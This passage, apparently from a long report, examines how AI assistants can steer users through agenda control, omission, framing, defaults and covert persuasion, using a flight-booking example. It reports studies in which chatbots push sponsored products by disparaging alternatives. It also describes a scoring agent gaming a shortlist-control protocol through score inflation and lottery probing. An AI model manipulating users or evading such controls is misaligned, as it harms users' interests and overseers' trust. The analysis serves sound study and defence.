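The figures of $160 and $130 depend on overspending and underspending being equally bad. Romer and Rosenthal need only assume that each voter has one ideal figure and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. If each dollar too much bothers the shopkeeper twice as much as each dollar too little, the limit from a status quo of $40 is $130 instead of $160, but it still rises as the status quo gets worse.

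The setter also knows exactly what voters want. An assistant without that knowledge has to be more careful. Suppose it thinks the shopkeeper's ideal is equally likely to be $80 or $100, and current spending is $40. The most the shopkeeper would accept is then either $120 or $160. Proposing $160 would work only half the time, for average spending of $100, so the assistant does better by proposing $120, which always passes. Learning more about the user would let it ask for more, so an assistant that knows its user well can serve them better or take more from them, depending on its aims.

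Finally, the model allows for only a single vote and no other offers. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Many users can easily check the airline's website themselves, which limits what a greedy assistant can get away with, though they may not do so often.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on Oregon school districts, where the budget a board could set without a vote depended on the district's 1916 tax base. If the model is right, districts with a small 1916 base should spend more today than otherwise similar districts, because their voters face a worse fallback. The 1978 paper explains the prediction but doesn't report the result.

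### The sequence of decisions

A setter who can make several proposals may do even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who adapts each new proposal to whatever passed before. Even though the legislators think ahead and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, the setter gets their favourite outcome, whatever the initial policy. The result requires a condition on the legislators' preferences that holds in many settings, including disputes over how to divide money.

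This works partly because a legislature has many members, so the setter can win each vote with a different majority. A single user with stable preferences is harder to lead astray this way, because each proposal they accept has to be at least as good for them as the last one. The shopkeeper who started at $40 would therefore never go past $160, however many proposals the assistant made.

Agenda control also works on real groups. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, Levine and Plott noted that groups with many alternatives often narrow them down first, through a committee, a chairman or common consent, and then choose among the rest by a fixed procedure. Their interest was partly practical, because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to own and of what kinds. Their companion paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978),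 concludes that within some range of circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda", but adds that nobody yet knew how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) then ran experiments in a setting designed to encourage group discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose.

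The order of votes can change the result because majority preferences can form a cycle. Three club members could rank three aircraft so that most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If the club votes on two of them and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

A single person can get into the same position if they compare options on several counts. Suppose the flight assistant has found three later flights:

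| Flight | Change fee | Arrival home | Seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:45 | $90 | Earliest | Middle |
| 7:50 | $120 | Second | Extra legroom |
| 9:15 | $60 | Latest | Aisle |

The user compares two flights at a time on fee, arrival and seat, and picks the one that is better on two of the three. The 6:45 then beats the 7:50 on fee and arrival, the 7:50 beats the 9:15 on arrival and seat, and the 9:15 beats the 6:45 on fee and seat. An assistant can sell the 6:45 by offering the other two first. The user picks the 7:50, then sees the 6:45 and switches to it. If the assistant offered the flights in a different order, the same user could end up with the 7:50 or the 9:15. Users are less easily steered this way if they see all three flights at once, because they can notice that no flight wins every comparison and think about which count matters most.

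The order of questions can also matter to someone whose preferences are consistent. The assistant might first ask, "Do you need to be at Thursday's meeting?" The user says yes, and the assistant then shows only flights that leave after it. The user could also have attended if the meeting were moved to the morning, but the assistant assumed it had to be at 2:30 p.m. The user answered correctly both times but never got to consider the option they would have liked best.

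### Matters that never come up

If the shopkeeper already spends $120 a month but their ideal is still $100, they would accept a cut. An assistant that favours more spending has no reason to propose one, so it says nothing and the shopkeeper keeps paying $20 a month more than they want to. Romer and Rosenthal's setter behaves the same way whenever the status quo is at or above the median voter's ideal.

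Political scientists argued over this kind of silence in the early 1960s. To find out who held power in American cities, scholars often looked at who prevailed when an issue came to a decision. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses the power to keep a matter from coming up at all, which *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of their work, calls the "second face of power". People can exercise it, for example, by shaping procedures or beliefs so that only safe topics seem fit for discussion. A researcher who counts only the votes will then find no conflict and no sign of power.

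A log of an assistant's actions has the same weakness. If the assistant never mentions the clash, the log contains no unapproved action and no overruled refusal, even though the user never learned there was anything to decide. In the other steps a proposal passes through, the user at least has a message to question or refuse.

An assistant has to be silent about most things, of course, so silence can't count as manipulation merely because it affects the outcome.

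*Nondecisions and Power* makes a similar objection to Bachrach and Baratz, arguing that they failed to separate matters that someone covertly suppresses from matters that go unheard because of a general bias in how a community works. It also argues that their approach doesn't help anyone study power empirically. An assistant's silence about a cheaper option can likewise have several causes. The maker may have told it to stay quiet about competitors, the user may have chosen a high threshold for interruptions, or the model may have missed the option. The user experiences all three in the same way, though they call for different remedies.

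Failures to raise a matter should be easier to study in software than in a city, because testers can plant matters for the assistant to find. They could put 200 problems of similar importance into test accounts, including 100 that would earn the assistant's maker a commission if the assistant raised them. If the assistant mentions 80 of those and 40 of the others, it favours its maker's interests. The test would show roughly how large the bias is, but not whether anyone intended it. A record of what the assistant considered but withheld would also help, although it couldn't include anything the assistant failed to notice.

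### Taking the shortlist away from the agent

Two researchers at the bank Grupo Santander want to limit this kind of influence by design. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) define "selection power" as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping which options exist, controlling which ones people see, and structuring the reasons and framing that go with them. In a failure they call "cosmetic alignment", every option the agent presents passes every rule, and the logs and explanations are in order, but the results still drift away from what the organization wanted because of what the agent left out or how it presented the rest.

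De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz divide an agent's autonomy into three parts: cognition (reasoning about the options), selection (generating, filtering, ranking and presenting them) and action (carrying one out). An agent can have high autonomy in one part and low autonomy in another. For example, a flight assistant that needs approval for every booking has little autonomy in action, but it has a great deal in selection if it alone decides which flights the user sees. The two authors would restrict selection and action but not cognition, at least where decisions carry high stakes and are hard to reverse.

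Their system does this by giving most of the selection to fixed software that the agent can't change:

1. A program with no goals of its own generates more candidates than necessary and freezes the list.
2. The agent scores every candidate and writes reasons for and against each one. It can't add or remove any.
3. A second program removes candidates that break a rule or fall below a minimum score, along with any that another candidate beats across the board. It limits how far extreme scores can count and keeps some variety. A weighted lottery then settles which candidates go through. The system commits to the random numbers before the agent scores anything and reveals them only afterwards, so the agent can't adapt its scores to them.
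4. A final check requires arguments on both sides and certain facts, such as the risks, and shuffles the order. It blocks any output that fails.

For the flight, the first program might always list every later departure, along with the options of moving the meeting, joining it by phone from the airport, and doing nothing. The agent could score the 6:45 highest, but it couldn't hide the other options from the software that makes the shortlist.

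#### How well it held up

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the system on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and quarterly business reviews. For each task, the system had to shortlist financial AI agents. The researchers then had the scoring agent try five ways of cheating. An attempt succeeded if it biased what the system presented without causing a block.

| What the scoring agent did | Success rate |
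| --- | --- |
| Exaggerated the scores of the candidates it favoured | 83.3% |
| Gave every candidate a score just above the minimum | 74.8% |
| Varied the scale of its scores to test the lottery | 34.4% |
| Wrote more arguments for than against its favourites | 30.0% |
| Tried to influence the order of presentation | 0% |

These rates are averages over many versions of the system, including some with one or more safeguards switched off. With every safeguard on, 45.3% of attacks still succeeded. Without the rule that keeps some variety on the list, the figure rose to 57.3%. Letting the agent see the random numbers in advance did not change the overall rate, although the paper describes secrecy as necessary. Two versions with much stricter requirements stopped every attack, but only by blocking every run, which made them useless because the user never saw any options.

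The paper concludes that the system prevents an agent from guaranteeing a particular outcome but leaves it some influence over the odds. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The main measure of concentration is the chance that the most favoured candidate makes the shortlist, minus one divided by the number of candidates shown. With all the safeguards on, it averaged 0.814, so the favourite made the list more than 81% of the time. If the list had six places, the figure would be about 98%, which is close to a guarantee. The measure is also hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish a candidate the agent promoted unfairly from one that was simply the best. Even a random choice of six candidates out of ten would score about 0.43.

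The tests also omit the most relevant threat for a proactive assistant, which is that it leaves out a good option. None of the five attacks involved this because the agent never had the power to do it. That is a reasonable consequence of the design, but whoever writes the program that generates the candidates now has that power, and could still leave out the option of moving the meeting. The paper compares its system favourably with conventional ones but reports no test of a conventional one. Most combinations had only a few trials, and the pool of candidates was small. No people took part, so the tests can't show whether anyone made better decisions.

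Using a lottery for personal matters has another problem. If the software picked three of six options with equal chances, it would drop the user's favourite half the time. A weighted lottery would drop it less often, but the weights come from the agent's scores, which the agent can manipulate.

### When a shorter list helps

In one experiment, people did better when an AI removed most of their options, with no way to restore them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The map was a grid of 100 tiles, and fire spread at random from burning tiles to healthy neighbours. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out. The round ended when nothing was burning, and the score was the number of healthy tiles left.

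An AI trained on the game gave each burning tile a value, scaled so that the best was 1 and the worst was 0. The player could choose only tiles whose value was within a set distance, ε, of the best, though the system also added a little randomness. Suppose five tiles have values of 1, 0.96, 0.93, 0.6 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose any of the first three. If ε is 0, they can choose only the best tile, and if it is 1, they can choose any tile. The game faded the tiles the player could not choose, and clicking on them did nothing.

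Players did best with ε at around 0.1, when they scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice on a measure based on how many tiles they lost to the fire. The AI alone also did much better than unaided players, but players choosing from its shortlist beat it by 2.31%, so they weren't just following it. The AI seems to have removed many of their worst moves while leaving them enough room to improve on its own choices.

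The second gain is small, and Straitouri and colleagues measured it at the best of roughly 40 settings, which may overstate it slightly. They call the task a toy game and say studies of real decisions should follow. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating every omission as a loss to the user. This AI had a great deal of selection power by the Santander definition, since it alone determined what people could choose, and people benefited from that power.

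Several features of the game made this possible. Everyone agreed on the goal of saving trees, the computer could measure it exactly, and the AI served no other purpose. Straitouri and colleagues also chose the length of the list based on the players' scores, whereas an AI vendor might choose the length that sells the most upgrades. Flight choices have no agreed score. One person would pay $90 to stay for the whole meeting, while another would leave early to see their children, and an assistant can't call either choice mistaken without knowing a lot about that person's life.

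### Advice that uses up the user's options

Knowing what the user values may not be enough either. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated an adviser that knew how much its user valued each option, always told the truth and had no aims of its own. The adviser still reduced four equally good options to one.

In a simpler first simulation, the adviser only watches. A simulated person chooses at random among four options that pay 1, 4, 10 or 100, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. At each of 10,000 steps, the adviser estimates the options' values from recent results and notes which looks best. A perfect adviser would favour none of them, but this one ranked the four options first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. The option with the rarest and largest prize ranked first least often because it looks poor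 during the long gaps between wins.

In the next simulation, the values of the four options to the person drifted at random, as tastes do. Without an adviser, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an adviser that recommended whichever option currently seemed most valuable, and assumed that each recommendation made that option more valuable to the person. Although this effect was only one two-hundredth the size of the random changes, by the end the person was choosing one option almost every time.

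A small push can do this because random changes partly cancel out, while the adviser keeps pushing in one direction. If it recommended the same option at all 10,000 steps, its pushes would add up to 50 full-sized random changes, all upwards. The effect also reinforces itself, because the adviser recommends an option more often as it becomes more valuable, and those recommendations raise its value further.

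Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. An adviser that used only the person's original values still narrowed the choice, but more slowly. A hard limit on how far advice could change an option's value kept more of the options in use.

The simulation relies heavily on the assumption that a recommendation makes an option more valuable. If people sometimes tire of what they are told to like, the loop could weaken or reverse. The simulated person also faces the same four options 10,000 times, which resembles choosing music or lunch more than choosing a flight. The simulation shows that honest advice can have this effect under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

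Mitelut and colleagues object to an adviser leaving a person with only one option, even if the person now loves it. They think that people's ability to pursue different goals later matters in itself, and that an adviser shouldn't get credit for satisfying wants it produced. One could argue that the person lost nothing, since they collected more total reward in the simulation with the adviser than without it. But the objection seems right at least for cases where the person would have been unhappy to learn in advance where the advice would lead.

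### Telling filtering from steering

The wildfire game and the simulation differ most in whether the AI could change the standard for judging its own work. In the game, the AI's shortlist could not change whether a tile counted as burnt or healthy. In the simulation, the adviser's recommendations changed what the person valued, so the score rose partly because the values had changed. A designer who tuned that adviser as Straitouri and colleagues tuned theirs, by picking the version whose users score highest, might well pick the version that used up the most options.

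For everyday assistants, a designer could check the filter by sometimes turning it off. Suppose an assistant normally shows three of the six options it has found, but shows all six one time in ten. If the user almost never picks one of the three it would have hidden, the filter is saving them time. If they pick one of those three in 30% of the full lists, the filter regularly removes something they want. The designer could also check what the hidden options have in common, to tell random mistakes from a pattern that steers the user, such as mostly hiding the cheap options or those that earn the assistant's maker nothing. A filter can steer the user this way even if nobody designed it to.

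This check can't detect an option that the assistant never found, such as moving the meeting, so somebody has to compare the assistant's lists with those from another source. The check also becomes less informative if the user's tastes shift towards what the assistant usually shows. Comparing the user's recent choices with those from their first weeks with the assistant might reveal such a shift, although people's tastes also change for other reasons.

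Users can protect themselves more directly if they can easily see what the assistant left out and ask for something else. When the assistant recommends the 6:45 flight, a short addition such as "I found five later flights, and your colleague may be able to move the meeting" gives the user a real chance to change the plan. Straitouri and colleagues deliberately prevented people from choosing excluded moves, which made sense in their game because those moves were mostly bad by a standard that everyone shared. An assistant that handles someone's travel, money or free time rarely has such a standard, so it should let the user see and choose the other options.

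## How wording, order and defaults affect the user's choice

An assistant can show its user every option and still lead them towards one by how it describes the options, which it puts first and which it selects in advance. Behavioural economists call the deliberate design of such details "choice architecture". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), following Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defines a "nudge" as any part of this design that shifts people's behaviour without removing options or altering incentives.

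Nudges leave the user's decision authority intact. Suppose the flight assistant lists all five later flights and the option of moving the meeting, but puts the 6:45 at the top, marks it "best for you" and highlights its button. The user can still pick any of the six options. The framework for educational software in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) has one step for identifying who can start, veto or override an action and a separate step for examining how the software presents the choices.

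### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that wording affects choices is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group of 152 read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 read them in terms of deaths.

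| Version | Certain programme | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people live: chosen by 72% | One chance in three that all 600 live, otherwise none: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die: chosen by 22% | One chance in three that nobody dies, otherwise all 600: chosen by 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, since saving 200 of the 600 means losing the other 400. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50% of the students (72 minus 22) would have answered the other version differently. This is an inference, because each student saw only one version.

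Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each additional death also feels a little less bad than the one before, so losing 400 people for certain feels worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. The credit-card industry seems to have understood this when it asked that shops treat the higher card price as the normal one and offer a "cash discount", because customers will give up a discount more readily than pay a surcharge.

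Later studies found the same pattern, but weaker. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain programme in the "lives saved" version and 41.0% in the "deaths" version. On another platform, Prime Panels, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%. At least 33% of people in the first sample and 27% in the second would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording.

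Part of the effect may come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. Most earlier experiments found that the effect disappeared when both options were described in full. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the test with 1,697 American adults and scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the effect remained. Full descriptions are still a sensible precaution, because other kinds of incomplete description can enlarge the effect or reverse it.

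*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that people react reliably to how a single quality is labelled, such as when beef is described as "80% lean" or "20% fat", although the effect shrinks or vanishes once they have tried the product. In most meta-analyses, however, it makes very little difference whether a message stresses the benefits of acting or the harm of not acting. An assistant's warning that "you'll regret it if you don't book now" may therefore influence the user less than the designer hopes.

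An assistant also frames a decision by choosing what information to present with it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator if they were buying it with a jacket for $140 in total. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said yes, but only 29% did when it cost $125. Similarly, a $90 change fee looks smaller when an assistant shows it beside the $3,000 cost of a business trip than beside the price of a $200 ticket.

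Separating decisions can hide a bad combination. In another of their problems, people made two choices on the same page:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices, one between a certain gain and a risky gain, and one between a certain loss and a risky loss. Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. But the opposite pair is better, because it offers a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair offers the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A proactive assistant that sends its proposals one at a time also leads its user to judge each one separately. The user might approve a later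 flight on Monday, a taxi on Tuesday and a hotel on Wednesday, but would have refused all three as a package.

### Defaults, order and the dispute over nudges

A default is the option a person gets unless they change it. In the main meta-analysis of defaults, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. The effect varied a lot between studies, and was larger when people read the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had it and would be giving it up by choosing something else. A personal assistant's defaults could easily have both advantages, because users expect the assistant to know what suits them.

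The evidence for nudges in general is much more disputed. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, since studies that detect an effect are more likely to appear in journals. In a reply the same year, Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and others estimated how many weak or negative results were missing and corrected for them, which reduced the average effect to 0.04.

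After the correction, the reply found evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information or reminders, but left the question open for those that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. It also found that effects differed widely between studies, so some nudges probably work even if the average is close to zero. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reached a more moderate conclusion in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), using the records of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", including unpublished ones. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers.

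Default effects are therefore the most likely to be real, though publication bias may have inflated the estimate of 0.68 too. The framing effect in the disease problem is better supported than most nudges because it keeps replicating in large new samples. An average over reminders, calorie labels and pension forms is a poor guide for an assistant's designer anyway. A preselected button is a default, so the relevant evidence is the research on defaults.

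Order seems to matter mainly because it affects what people look at. Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers were more likely to click on a hotel near the top, but a high position didn't make them more likely to book it once they had clicked. Order should therefore matter more in a list of 40 flights than in a message that lists only three, because the user can easily read all three.

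### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI assistant can go further than a form or a list, because it writes a new message for each user and can answer their objections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this can change people's opinions in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Velez and colleagues then divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

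- One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

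The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site after five weeks. This rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whom the argument reached. A passing mention has little effect, and the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

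These results are reassuring about elections but are much weaker evidence about which flight someone takes. The chatbot had to wait for its users to mention money or work, whereas a proactive assistant makes its own openings, and a message proposing the 6:45 flight is entirely about that flight. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but often measured the covert effect days or weeks after the last mention. Among people who'd had an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. People usually answer a flight proposal within minutes, before any effect has had time to fade.

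Users making small practical choices have some protection that voters lack. They can look up the fare, they know how they feel about getting home at midnight, and they find out on Friday whether the trip was worth it, whereas few people ever learn whether their opinion on basic income was right. Users could still be more or less easily swayed than voters overall, so experiments on actual purchases are a better guide.

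### Books, flights and donations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an assistant's recommendation. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

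| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

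The detection score is the share of the books a person suspected that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Putting sponsored books first made little difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34 points, although it still searched the same catalogue and showed results in the same kind of list.

The chatbots did much of this by talking down the alternatives. Adding caveats and warnings to the other books was the tactic most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored one, followed by describing the others in a flat, perfunctory way. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. Outright false claims were rare, so fact-checking each message would have missed most of the influence.

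The experiment probably overstates how much a chatbot would influence a choice people care about. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book they had picked, more than 60% took the dollar. Changing someone's choice between books they value at less than a dollar can't be very hard. Participants who followed the chatbot also lost little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were, on average, as good as the others, whereas a business would sponsor whatever earns it the most.

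AI agents can also lead people to worse options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent that was either neutral or had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. Participants who talked to a manipulative agent afterwards rated the promoted options 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than those who talked to the neutral one, and rated the best options 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

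In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants that the company preferred to sell certain airlines' tickets, but left them free to recommend any flight. When the choice was between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked for a specific flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and some nearly always described it more favourably than the requested one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and no travellers took part, so the tests don't measure how the models' responses would affect what people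 book.

Ordinary advice seems to have much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

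One likely reason is that ChatGPT mostly agreed with people. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave away the full £97 all 20 times, but in conversation its suggestions averaged £36.70. Nobody had told it to persuade anyone. This result and the neutral chatbot in the book experiment suggest that an assistant's influence depends mostly on what its developer has instructed or trained it to do, which is also why developers write rules against manipulation.

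### Can any presentation be neutral?

The usual objection to requiring assistants to present options without framing them is that nobody can do it. Some flight has to come first in the list, the message has to mention either the meeting or the late arrival first, and a screen with no button selected still favours whatever happens if the user does nothing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a broader version of this point about careers and other major decisions, arguing that the options AI systems set out are never "a neutral menu awaiting choice" because the systems also affect which futures seem realistic or responsible.

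The objection is right about the rule, but some presentations are still better than others. A teacher also has to put exam questions in some order, and can still be blamed for hiding the easy ones at the back. We can tell better presentations from worse in at least three ways, though each has gaps.

Consistency is the easiest to measure. A designer can randomly assign users to equivalent wordings and compare how many approve in each group. The difference in approval rates is the minimum share of users whose answer depended on the wording, as in the disease problem. The designer can also test the assistant without users. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned sponsorship to airlines, so an impartial model should have described the sponsored flight as better no more than half the time. If the description changes when only the sponsor changes, the assistant is favoring the sponsor.

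This test doesn't show which wording produces the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who discover an inconsistency in their own choices often don't know how to resolve it. The test also works only for descriptions that contain the same information. Kühberger separates these from "emphasis" frames, which draw attention to different aspects of a matter. For example, aid to the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as government spending. "Keep your meeting for $90" and "get home at midnight for $90" are emphasis frames, so a user who says yes to the first and no to the second may be responding sensibly to different information.

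Disclosure has a weaker record. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling a message as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive it was. Neither kind of label tells people what the assistant did to influence them. A disclosure such as "This airline pays us, and I described its rivals in less detail" might work better, but few companies would volunteer it.

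A third approach is to ask whether users still endorse their choice once they know how the assistant influenced it. Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, but by only 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so the five-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their mind. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, so they seem to have learned something from the specific explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

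Most of the remaining readers were presumably content, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But people may stick with a choice simply because they have made it, and the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues showed how advice could produce the preferences that later lead people to approve of it. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", which helps a little. An assistant could check the answer by asking its user a week after the trip whether they were glad they changed flights. It should also ask after trips where the user refused the change, or its maker will hear only about the proposals that users accepted.

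### One proposal in three wordings

Suppose the user can keep the 3:10 flight or move to the 6:45. Each of these messages contains the same facts, and none changes the booking until the user answers.

1. "You can make Thursday's client meeting for $90. I'd move you to the 6:45 flight, and you'd be home at midnight. Shall I book it?"
2. "You'd be home at midnight on Thursday and pay $90. That's for the 6:45 flight, which would let you make the client meeting. Shall I book it?"
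3. "I've lined up the 6:45 flight for Thursday. You'll make the client meeting and be home at midnight, for $90." Below this are a large "Confirm" button and a small link that reads "No, keep the 3:10".

| Wording | What stands out | Apparent starting point | What a refusal seems to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The meeting | Missing the meeting | Passing up a chance to attend |
| 2 | The late night and the fee | The evening at home as planned | Avoiding a loss |
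| 3 | The assistant's plan | Already being on the 6:45 | Undoing something that is arranged |

If losses weigh more than gains, the second message should get the fewest approvals. The third may well get the most, because it has the features that made defaults effective: it looks like a recommendation and like something the user already has. Suppose a company tries all three on similar users and finds approval rates of 70%, 55% and 80%. At least a quarter of its users would have answered the third message differently from the second, though all of them had the final say. If the company kept whichever message got the most approvals, it would choose the third, even if nobody there intended to pressure anyone.

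A fairer message would describe both flights in full. If the two take equally long, it could look like this:

| | Client meeting | Home | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the 3:10 | Miss it | About 8:25 p.m. | None |
| Move to the 6:45 | Attend | Midnight | $90 |

Users can also ask for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested this on 12 models whose instructions favoured sponsored products. When the user's message asked for a comparison, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. With two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero in 200 trials. For GPT-4o, one of those two, the most effective change to the developer's instructions lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. The test involved no human shoppers. Users also have to suspect a problem, or be in the habit of requesting comparisons, before they will ask for one.

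Even a table involves choices about what to compare. This one has no column for how tired the user will be on Friday, and a user reading from left to right sees the meeting before the late arrival. But it puts the evening at home and the meeting side by side, so the user can compare them without having to work out what the message made less prominent.

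## When approval becomes a formality

A table that compares two flights helps only a user who reads it. Someone who taps "yes" between two calls has the same right to refuse as someone who spends five minutes on the fares, but much less influence over which flight they take. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this difference. It defines formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as effective control over decisions, which someone without formal authority can have. In one of its examples, a company's top executives have the right to decide on its divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them, without knowing enough to reject a bad one.

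### An uninformed boss

In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one blindly. The decision then goes as follows:

1. The boss studies the projects. With probability E, the boss learns what each one is worth, and otherwise learns nothing.
2. The subordinate also studies them, and learns what each one is worth with probability *e*.
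3. If the subordinate is informed, they propose the project they like best.
4. If the boss is informed, they pick their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposed. If not, they accept the proposal, if there is one.

The boss's favourite project is worth B to the boss. The subordinate's favourite is worth α·B to the boss on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well it serves the boss's interests. The boss's expected payoff is

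E·B + (1 − E)·*e*·α·B,

minus the cost of learning. The subordinate has real authority when an uninformed boss accepts their proposal, which happens with probability (1 − E)·*e*.

The user of an assistant is in the boss's position. Suppose the best plan for Thursday is worth 100 to the user, and the assistant finds something to propose 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9).

| Chance that the user is informed (E) | How well the assistant's favourite serves the user (α) | Assistant's proposal prevails | User's payoff before costs | Value of the right to overrule |
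| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 36% | 85.2 | 16.2 |
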